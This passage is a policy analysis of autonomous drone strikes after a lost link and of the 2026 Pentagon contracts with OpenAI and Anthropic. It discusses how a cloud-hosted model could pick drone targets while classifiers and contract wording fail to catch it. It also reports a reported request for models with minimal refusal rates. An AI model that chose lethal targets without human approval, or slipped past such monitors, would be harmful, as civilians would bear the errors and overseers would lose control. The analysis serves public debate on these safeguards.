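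Israel made this argument at talks in Geneva in September 2026, according to the South Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Its delegates said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack. They denied that using a weapon is lawful only if people foresee its effects, since unexpected things often happen in war.

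The reply is a good one, but its force depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose there is a constant chance p each minute that something happens that would have changed the decision. The chance that the original reasons still hold after t minutes is

(1 − p)ᵗ

For a truck on a rural road, p, the chance that the reasons for approval stop holding in any given minute, might be 1 per cent. The reasons would then have a 99 per cent chance of still holding after a shell's one-minute flight, but only a 70 per cent chance after the 36 minutes between approval and impact in the invented strike. For a warship at sea, p might be 0.01 per cent, and the chance after 36 minutes would be more than 99 per cent. On a market street, where p might be 5 per cent, it would be only 16 per cent. These rates are invented, and real events don't come at a steady pace. But because the rate can vary so much between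 targets, no fixed number of minutes can separate a valid approval from an expired one.

The Rendulic case protects a commander who made an honest mistake about facts they could not check, but it offers less protection to one who could have checked, or who chose a weapon that made checking impossible when another was available.

When a drone searches for its own target, the commander must predict which object it will pick as well as what will be in the area. In the earlier example with 22 trucks in view, the drone hit the approved truck in only about 36 of every 100 searches. A commander who knew that figure could still judge the risk and accept it, and would be responsible for the result. But a person can be responsible for a result without controlling it. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend, for example, shares the blame if the friend crashes.

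Approval before launch counts as control of the attack when a person has picked the object or place and the reasons for attacking it are likely to still hold at impact. When the drone picks the object, the people who approve the launch control only the limits of the attack and the risk they accept. That may be enough in a bay that contains only warships, but it is not enough on a road that farmers use.

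### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command*, the 2026 proposal by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, would centre the human role on those limits. In the invented strike, the order might have been to destroy artillery supply trucks on one road before 12:40, and to break off if the drone saw more than two civilian vehicles nearby. By giving that order, the commander would have exercised command even though nobody chose the truck the drone hit.

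This accurately describes what people decide in such an attack, and it directs attention to whoever chose the drone's lost-contact setting. But "command" could become too easy a standard to meet, because every drone with a mission file has some purpose and some limits.

Command over human troops also continues after the order. A lieutenant who finds a clinic beside the target can report back, and the commander can change the plan. A drone without a link can't report back, so the commander has no role beyond what the crew loaded before contact failed. In that situation, command is the same as early approval, and calling it command doesn't settle whether early approval is enough.

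### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy already lets a person complete the required judgement before launch. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require them to control the weapon until impact.

The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Meeting the design standard therefore doesn't make a particular attack lawful, because an operator who uses a well-designed screen carelessly can still break the law.

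What a drone may do after its link fails depends on its category. A semi-autonomous drone may continue toward a truck that an operator selected, but its category does not allow it to pick another if it loses that one. An autonomous drone may keep searching. However, autonomous weapons normally need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

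The directive's limits on time and area apply to both kinds of drone, but a drone can lose its link without breaching them. If the commander in the invented strike had set a 12:40 time limit and a two-kilometre radius, a drone that lost contact inside that radius at 12:34 could still attack at 12:36 without exceeding either limit.

The overdue revision of the directive could restore the explicit 2012 rule on lost communications or relax the review by senior officials. The revision would also matter to companies such as OpenAI, whose Pentagon contract refers to the directive.

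### The text that states adopted in Geneva

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on a text about autonomous weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives 4 September as the date of adoption, while Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The dates are compatible because the chair had proposed that afternoon to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its official end.

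The text is not binding. The day before its adoption, France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Its definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad, because a weapon built only to destroy equipment might still count, since debris from its target can fall on people.

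A few hours before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the definition. He said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. On this reading, a drone that can search for its own targets is an autonomous weapon even when its crew uses it only to follow marked trucks, and an army could not change that by ordering crews to leave the search function off.

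He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have identified a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group. If they give the weapon a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack, the weapon still falls under the definition. A drone that searches for targets therefore still falls under it even if someone approved "military trucks" before launch. The explanation does not settle the case of a tank formation that scatters while the drones are on their way.

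The drafts and the final text describe the human role differently, which matters for approval before launch. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (draft, December 2025) referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair's later summary of the adopted text refers to control and human judgement. 한겨레21 reports that the order of these words became one of the sharpest disputes in the talks. Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep "human" in front of both nouns, because "control" alone could mean control by a machine without a person.

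Pakistan explained the ideas of judgement and control in 2025. Judgement means answering questions such as whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting, stopping or redirecting the attack. Limiting a weapon's area, duration and target type also counts as control, according to 한겨레21. An operator who loses the link would therefore keep the control built into those limits but lose the power to stop or redirect the attack.

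### The clauses that disappeared

A draft of June 2026 would have been more specific. 한겨레21 compared it with the final report and found that the group had dropped several safeguards:

- a rule that nobody may use these weapons when they cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires
- a rule that a weapon's targets or mission limits must not change substantially during operation unless a person makes or approves the change
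- a limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out on its own
- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works

The rule on changing targets is the most relevant to a drone without a link. It would probably have stopped a drone from switching from a truck that an operator had marked to another one. But it might not have stopped a drone that set out with permission to attack any military truck, because picking the next truck would not change its mission. Türkiye said on the last afternoon that one paragraph on the human role did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised. An army could have satisfied such a rule by broadening the original permission.

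IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. American delegates objected to a rule on anticipating effects because they thought it repeated another provision, which allows these weapons to be used only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the rule had long been in the draft without objection and only reflected existing law. If both are right, deleting the rule changed no legal duty, but it removed a sentence that critics could have quoted against a drone whose target nobody could foresee.

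The final text still affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, Human Rights Watch notes. In den Bosch told a later meeting that people must be able to understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the text is weaker on technical transparency than the Pentagon's directive, which requires technologies and data sources that personnel can audit.

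### What the ICRC and campaigners want

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law in two ways. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, described in words close to those of the treaty against anti-personnel mines as weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A tank, unlike a bus, rarely becomes civilian during a drone's flight.

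This proposal is a practical answer to the problem of early approval. It would allow people to approve some attacks in advance, but would confine autonomous weapons to targets whose status is unlikely to change. Some risk would remain, because a tank can stop beside a school and a detector can mistake a tractor for a tank. Attacks would still need limits on time and place, and a judgement about nearby civilians.

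The case for banning weapons that target people is stronger, because a person's status can change in a second. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In the reported test near Chasiv Yar, for example, a Russian soldier who raised his hands would have had nobody to surrender to. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons. Its blog returned to the subject on 3 December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

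Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The borrowed car example suggests that this is too strong, since people can deserve blame for a risk they created and then could not control. But the coalition is right that assigning blame after an attack does not protect the people attacked.

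### States that rely on existing law

Russia accepts that human control is an important way to ensure that these weapons comply with the law, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It told the September meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons have great advantages and could significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures. If each state may define human control, Russia could count programming a V2U before take-off as human control.

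The United States also argues that existing humanitarian law provides a framework, and prefers guidelines to a treaty. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quotes a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Russia, India and Türkiye supported that position. Both governments are right that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to drones. The dispute is about whether those duties are precise enough for an army to determine when an approval has expired, and neither government has proposed a test for that.

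Ukraine's position is less clear because accounts of it differ. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI itself at that stage, which makes less sense. A pilot who checks a vehicle and locks onto it could satisfy a verification rule even if jamming cut the link a few seconds later, but the use of the ten drones near Chasiv Yar could not have satisfied it.

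But UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ministry has working rules it has not turned into public policy. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told the outlet that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. His objection also applies to late approval, since a check ten seconds before impact provides little control if the person always agrees.

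### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members could have opened treaty negotiations at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. By September, 76 states had expressed support for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership. The legal news site Jurist cites a later count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. During the conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

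The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision that a majority supports. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. His newsletter favours a treaty, but his account of the result agrees with Jurist's. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

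The treaty mandate had already disappeared before the change of verb, which drew the most attention. Løvold notes that even the two o'clock version left open whether the instrument would be binding. The final decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

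States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Russia opposes moving the subject to another forum. A treaty made without the main military powers could still influence manufacturers and public opinion, but it would not bind the American or Russian armies unless those countries joined.

### What the rules would require of a drone that has lost contact

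Suppose an operator marks a truck and the link then fails. The drone could keep following that truck or, if it loses sight of the truck, search for another. Existing humanitarian law applies in both cases, alongside any requirements in the table. The table's entries for the UN text and the ICRC's proposals apply the general wording of those documents to this example.

| Rule | Status | Keeps following the marked truck | Searches for another truck |
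|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | American military policy | Allowed within limits on time and area | Needs approval as an autonomous weapon, and the same limits apply |
| Ukrainian ministry rules, as described by UNITED24 Media | National rules, with no official public policy | Probably allowed if a person verified the truck late in the flight | Prohibited |
| UN text, September 2026 | Not binding | Allowed if people exercised enough control and judgement | Not banned as such, but the same condition applies |
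| ICRC proposals | Not adopted | Probably allowed | Allowed only for objects that are military by nature |
| Review Conference decision, November 2026 | A mandate to draft | No new requirement | No new requirement |

The ICRC's proposal would prohibit a drone from searching for an ordinary truck that an army has borrowed, because the truck is a military objective only because of its use. It would permit a drone to target a missile launcher on a truck chassis. It would completely ban drones that search for people.

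The UN text leaves the most room for disagreement because it does not specify when people must exercise "control and human judgement". Russia could argue that people exercised both before launch, while Stop Killer Robots could argue that control ended when the drone lost its link. The expert group could settle this by 2028 with a rule on what a drone may do after it loses contact, but any member of the convention can block that rule.

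## Does keeping an AI model in the cloud keep it out of weapons?

Rules about lost contact apply to the drone, but in February 2026 the Pentagon and two AI companies argued about the other half of the hybrid kill chain, the large model in the data centre. OpenAI signed an agreement that keeps its models in the cloud, and argues that this rules out their use in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had reportedly turned down a similar offer. Cloud hosting keeps the model off the drone and lets the company monitor and withdraw the service, but a model in the cloud could still choose what a drone attacks.

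### The February dispute

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. Anthropic's terms forbade the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. The company refused, and on 27 February Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. OpenAI completed its own agreement that night.

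The talks probably ended over surveillance rather than autonomous weapons. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, which relies on one unnamed source familiar with the negotiations, reports that the Pentagon offered on the last day to drop qualifiers such as "as appropriate" from its promises about weapons and surveillance. According to the source, the deal then failed because the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data about Americans. The wording on weapons had been a serious obstacle until then. A person who spoke to Bloomberg said Anthropic feared that the terms offered earlier that week would let the department set the restrictions aside whenever it thought this necessary.

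### What OpenAI says cloud hosting prevents

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three uses that the company forbids, including directing autonomous weapons systems. OpenAI argues that its contract could not permit fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment" and the company does not supply models for edge devices. It also describes several safeguards that work alongside cloud hosting.

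| Safeguard | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only hosting | Keeps the model's files off drones and lets OpenAI correct or withdraw the model | It can't take back instructions that a drone has already received |
| Classifiers, small models that monitor the large one | Flag or block a forbidden request | They may not show what people or machines do with the answer |
| OpenAI staff with security clearances | Help users, investigate problems and improve the safeguards | OpenAI does not say that they approve individual uses |
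| The right to end the contract | Gives the Pentagon a reason to keep to the terms | OpenAI must first find out about a violation |

Hosting gives OpenAI an advantage over a company that hands over its model. If an army copies a model onto 10,000 drones, the developer can't see how it's used or correct a dangerous fault in every copy. If the developer hosts the model, it can correct the fault by changing one service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making but are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong.

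OpenAI also writes that its cleared staff are "in the loop", which for a weapon would mean that they approve each attack. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company does not want to weigh in on specific lawful military actions. Its staff may therefore be able to see how the military uses the models, but they don't approve each strike.

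### Why Anthropic reportedly rejected the cloud offer

According to The Atlantic's source, someone suggested during the talks that the Pentagon could settle the disagreement over weapons by promising to keep Anthropic's models in the cloud. Under this proposal, the models could combine intelligence before an operation without making the decision to kill. Anthropic rejected the idea because it saw the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". The article doesn't attribute this argument to any named Anthropic official, and a spokesperson referred the magazine to an earlier company statement.

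The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through a programme called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The programme aims partly to move computing closer to the fighting, according to Hvylya's retelling of The Atlantic's report. A cloud provider can install servers at a command post and run the same software on them as in its data centres. OpenAI's post rules out edge devices but does not define them, so it is unclear whether such servers would count.

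The Atlantic reports that mesh networks linking drones on the battlefield can also include cloud data centres, and that armies will want to keep drones connected to the most powerful models for as long as possible. This is plausible for a war in which satellite links mostly work. It is less convincing near a Russian jammer, where a drone may lose contact with its own pilot, let alone a distant data centre. The more the enemy disrupts the link, the more sharply AI in the cloud is separated from AI on the drone.

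The source said that if a model in Virginia makes battlefield decisions, its location is "a distinction without much difference". This ethical point applies whatever the quality of the network. The source is right that location doesn't change who or what chose the target, but location does affect whether the developer can detect misuse, keep records and stop the service. OpenAI's case depends on those abilities.

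According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons and feared that they would endanger civilians and friendly troops, but it offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable. It did not reject them in principle. Moving a model to a data centre doesn't fix its errors, but a data centre can run a much larger model than a drone can, so a cloud model might choose targets better than one that fits on board. Both arguments are easier to judge for particular tasks.

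### A cloud model writes an intelligence summary

Suppose an analyst asks a cloud model to condense 200 reports about a warehouse into one page. The model is not connected to a drone, and its developer may be able to look up the request later. A person reads the page, and other people decide whether to attack. This is decision support, which neither company's ban on autonomous weapons covers.

The summary can still lead to a wrongful strike. If the model leaves out the one report that families are sheltering in the warehouse, a commander could study the summary carefully and approve an attack on them. A classifier would have nothing to flag, because the request is ordinary and the answer contains nothing forbidden. The error would be just as dangerous if the same model ran on a laptop at the command post. The analyst's chance of catching it depends on having access to the original reports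 and time to read them.

The Atlantic describes the cloud offer as keeping the AI "clean of any deadly errors that the drones made". That would be true of an error in the drone's tracking. But if the AI's summary is wrong, the drone may work perfectly and still hit the wrong building, because people told it to hit that one.

An AI agent could do more than summarize reports. Scientific American asks whether a company can keep to its ethical limits once agents are processing vast datasets and acting on their conclusions inside classified military networks. If an agent found a gap in the reports, it might send a surveillance drone to fill it, then move the warehouse up a target list because of what the drone saw. The model would still run in the cloud, but it would be influencing which places the army attacks.

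### A cloud model selects targets for drones

Suppose 12 drones are circling a district and sending pictures to a data centre. A large model that runs only in the data centre compares the vehicles in the pictures and assigns each drone a vehicle to pursue. A small tracker on each drone then follows that vehicle until impact.

The delay need not prevent a cloud model from choosing a drone's target. A 4G connection that uploads 16.3 megabits a second could send a 200-kilobyte picture (1.6 megabits) in about a tenth of a second. If the network adds another 0.07 seconds and the model needs ten seconds to answer, the drone receives its target about 10.2 seconds after taking the picture. That is far too slow for steering the final approach, but the tracker can do that, and the delay uses less than 1 per cent of a 20-minute flight.

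If a person examines and approves each of the 12 choices, this is decision support, with the usual risk that the person has too little time. If nobody does, the drones and the data centre together select and engage targets without further human intervention, which meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. That definition does not specify where the computers must be, so OpenAI's argument that such weapons require edge deployment is too broad. Some computing has to happen at the edge, but this can be a simple tracker from another supplier while the cloud model chooses the targets.

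Cloud hosting prevents the large model from choosing new targets for a drone that has lost its link. If the drones can only follow vehicles assigned by the cloud model, jamming the link stops target selection, and a drone that loses sight of its vehicle has to break off. OpenAI's claim is sound for a weapon that must keep selecting targets after losing contact, unless the drone carries other software that can take over.

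The developer also has limited time to prevent a strike by cutting off the service. Suppose the model assigns targets to 12 drones at noon, OpenAI discovers at 12:05 that nobody approved the targets, and the drones are due to strike at 12:10. OpenAI can stop the model from assigning more targets, but only the army can recall the 12 drones, and only if their communication links still work.

OpenAI might not discover the problem. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that classifiers can block a larger model from performing specific actions. They might recognise a request to rank vehicles for attack, but the request could be the same whether an officer will consider each suggestion or a program will pass it straight to a drone. The pattern of use might reveal the program, for example if requests arrive every few seconds all night. To be certain, OpenAI would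 need to see what happens after its model answers, including whether anyone pressed an approval button on another company's system.

Splitting the work also gives each supplier an excuse. The drone's maker can say its machine only pursued an assigned target, and the AI company can say its model was not in the weapon. Both statements would be true even if no person had chosen the target. The Pentagon's definitions address this problem on paper, because a drone counts as semi-autonomous only if a human operator, not a cloud model, selected its target.

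### A cloud model turns a spoken order into tasks

OpenAI's technology was part of an entry in the Pentagon's $100 million drone-command competition. Bloomberg reported on 13 February, two weeks before the classified agreement, that OpenAI had partnered with two defence technology companies that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg later identified Applied Intuition as the team's leader. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the work complied with its usage policy.

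The limits on the model's role are less certain. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said it would only translate commands, and a document Bloomberg reviewed also describes its job as translation. DroneDJ (2026), citing Bloomberg, calls this the "mission control" part of the proposal. These reports describe what the team planned, but not how the software has behaved in tests.

Suppose an officer says, "Watch the bridge and stop any military vehicle that tries to cross." A cloud model turns the order into tasks for four drones, with an area to patrol, a list of vehicle types and permission to attack. The officer didn't specify the types, so the model chooses them. If it includes pickup trucks because enemy fighters often use them, the drones could attack a farmer driving a pickup across the bridge.

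The developer can keep a record of the spoken order and the list the model produced. That would help an investigator find the error, and the developer could correct the model before the next mission. If jamming then cuts the link, the cloud model cannot reinterpret the order, but the drones still have the list and can go on attacking pickups under the model's instructions. Whether the officer saw the list before the drones received it matters more than where the model ran.

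A swarm that must work through jamming depends on decisions made on board. DroneDJ notes that each drone would need significant processing power and would have to act semi-independently. The competition also requires software that can eventually work without the cloud, which a model that stays in a data centre can't do. The team could use another company's model for that stage, or OpenAI could allow a version of its own to run outside the cloud. The cloud-only promise that OpenAI published in February applies to its agreement on classified networks, and may not apply to the competition, which is a separate project.

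Bloomberg reported that Anthropic submitted its own proposal to the competition during the tense negotiations over its limits on military use. That doesn't contradict its position if the software would have helped a person command drones without letting the drones choose targets on their own. But Anthropic's reported argument about the gradient between cloud and edge applies to its own proposal too, because any company's model can influence what drones attack if it interprets the orders.

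### What the contract wording leaves open

The main clause on weapons, which OpenAI published, allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". This restriction is narrower than OpenAI's own red line, which forbids directing autonomous weapons and includes none of these conditions.

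The last condition matters most. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to control every attack, and it permits weapons that select their own targets if senior officials approve them. If the Pentagon approved a drone that chooses its own targets, its lawyers could argue that no policy required human control in that case, so the contract did not forbid OpenAI's model from directing the drone. Read this way, the clause adds no restriction beyond those that already exist.

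"Independently" and "direct" are more open to interpretation. A model might not count as acting independently if a commander approved its general plan an hour earlier. According to The Decoder, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, argues that OpenAI could accept its models being part of an autonomous weapon as long as they didn't make the final decision. In the example with 12 drones, the Pentagon could say that the cloud model recommended the vehicles and that the trackers directed the attack.

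Altman summarized the agreement as reflecting a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". This is also weaker than a ban, because a commander can be responsible for launching a drone that then chooses its own target. Bloomberg noted that the principle was less strict than Anthropic's red line and close to existing Pentagon policy.

OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons because of the combined effect of its safeguards, cloud-only hosting, the contract and existing law. Combining protections is reasonable, since one can cover a gap in another. But cloud hosting does not cover the gap in this clause, because a model in a data centre can choose targets for drones whose use the Pentagon considers lawful.

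### Today's rules, written into the contract

A government could also change the rules after signing a contract. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the military must still follow those standards when using OpenAI's systems, even if the government later relaxes them.

The published clause cites the version of the Pentagon's directive dated 25 January 2023 and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The Pentagon is already due to revise that directive. The clause could be a useful protection because OpenAI could still insist on this requirement if a new directive dropped it.

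However, the date appears in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date, so the two sides could disagree about whether it means the policy of February 2026 or the policy in force when a drone attacks. OpenAI's explanation supports the first reading. Even on that reading, the contract preserves a policy that allows autonomous weapons after senior review, so it prevents the rules from getting weaker but doesn't add the requirement for human control that they lack.

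On 2 March, OpenAI announced new, clearer language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial companies. The announcement contained no new language on weapons, but the surveillance change shows that the parties could tighten a disputed clause within days when both wanted to.

### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had inherited an Anthropic contract with 25 pages of restrictions, including one against planning missile or bomb strikes. He said he asked the company to imagine hundreds of drones attacking a base at night while the troops slept. People could not respond to them all, but an AI system could aim a laser at one after another. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception.

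Michael then described missiles approaching at hypersonic speed, with 90 seconds to respond. He says Anthropic suggested he call whenever he needed another exception. Anthropic called this account "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December. Michael's general complaint is that nobody can predict every exception a department of three million people will need, and it doesn't depend on what Anthropic said that day.

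The drone-swarm example is a strong argument for autonomy in defence, and it shows why a complete ban on autonomous weapons could lead to deaths. It doesn't show that the Pentagon needs a frontier model to choose targets. If 300 drones fly at 30 metres a second and the laser can reach three kilometres, the defenders have 100 seconds, or a third of a second for each drone. A person could not aim the laser that quickly, and neither could a language model that needs ten seconds to answer, wherever it ran. A smaller, faster program at the base would suit the job better.

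Michael also objects to a company setting rules for the military. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that an AI company can't sell to the department and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a constitutional version of the argument, writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and the company may not know the secret facts behind an operation.

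Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private companies make decisions about warfare that are ultimately the duty of states. She objected both to companies recommending targets and to their deciding how strict the safeguards should be. Her view suggests that a contract is a poor substitute for public rules, though it does not support the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits.

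The argument against company rules is weaker when the company states its limits before signing. The army can buy from someone else, so a supplier that refuses one use of its product does not command it. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within hours. But switching suppliers takes time when software is already part of daily work. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that defence leaders had been alarmed to realise how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access would mean.

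That alarm grew after the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael says an Anthropic executive asked Palantir how the military had used Claude, and implied that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a restriction if it disapproved. Anthropic denies this and says it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. In a memorandum summarised by Bot Mutiny, Michael also cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's safeguards and the numbers inside the model. Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

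Cloud hosting worsens this conflict. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards and can update its classifiers while the military is using the models. These powers allow it to enforce its red lines, but they could also interrupt an operation. A military that wants to be sure its software will keep working has a reason to run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot check how people use it. OpenAI reduced the Pentagon's worry by accepting all lawful uses, but as a result its powers offer little protection against an autonomous strike that the Pentagon considers lawful.

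On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 law on supply-chain security (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A California court had set aside a separate designation of the company in August, and Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the September case was still pending on 20 November (Lawfare, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

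### What the emails and contracts show

Emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, became public in one of the lawsuits at the end of June. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei consistently ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses. In an email of 15 February, published in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Amodei told Michael that some of the company's intent might have been lost in the exchange over legal wording.

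Amodei pressed the two issues in private emails, which is evidence against Michael's earlier claim that they were "red herrings" that Anthropic promoted in the press because they sounded frightening. The emails also suggest that the two sides understood each other's main demands fairly well. The two sides disagreed about who should decide when an autonomous weapon was acceptable, and a promise about where a server was located would not have settled that.

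A separate lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the 2025 agreements covered uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf objects that this gives the companies a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead.

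The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A model's refusals are one way to stop a forbidden use, so if a hosted model almost never refused, preventing such uses would depend more on classifiers and staff.

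OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The documents make this less clear, because The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said it was not final. On 6 February, OpenAI had signed a paper indicating that it agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

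The denials may be accurate, since an office that handles thousands of pages can release the wrong file. The Pentagon promised to supply the correct document but gave no date. The later contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all of its text. Outsiders therefore can't check what the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed about how often the hosted models should refuse.

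## Which safeguards could keep a human decision, and what do they cost?

A contract with an AI company can't recall a drone that already has its instructions. The drone's next actions depend on settings that people chose before launch and on the army's rules for its own staff. These safeguards lead to missed targets, extra staff or delay for the army, and some protect much less than you would expect from their names.

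A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write some of these safeguards into American law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous systems and end an attack, and that the systems would have to record the data and logic behind each target. The requirements listed in the article do not include an expiry time for approvals or a cap on how many drones one person handles. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill does not explain what the human judgement it requires would look like.

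### Limits on area, time and target

Limits on area and time restrict what the drone can reach, so they contain the harm from a bad detector. Halving the radius of the search area removes about three-quarters of the vehicles that the drone could confuse with its target. Tight limits rule out few attacks on dug-in guns but many on moving trucks, because the search area has to allow for how far the target can move. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 6.7 kilometres during a ten-minute flight, so a circle certain to contain it would cover about 140 square kilometres.

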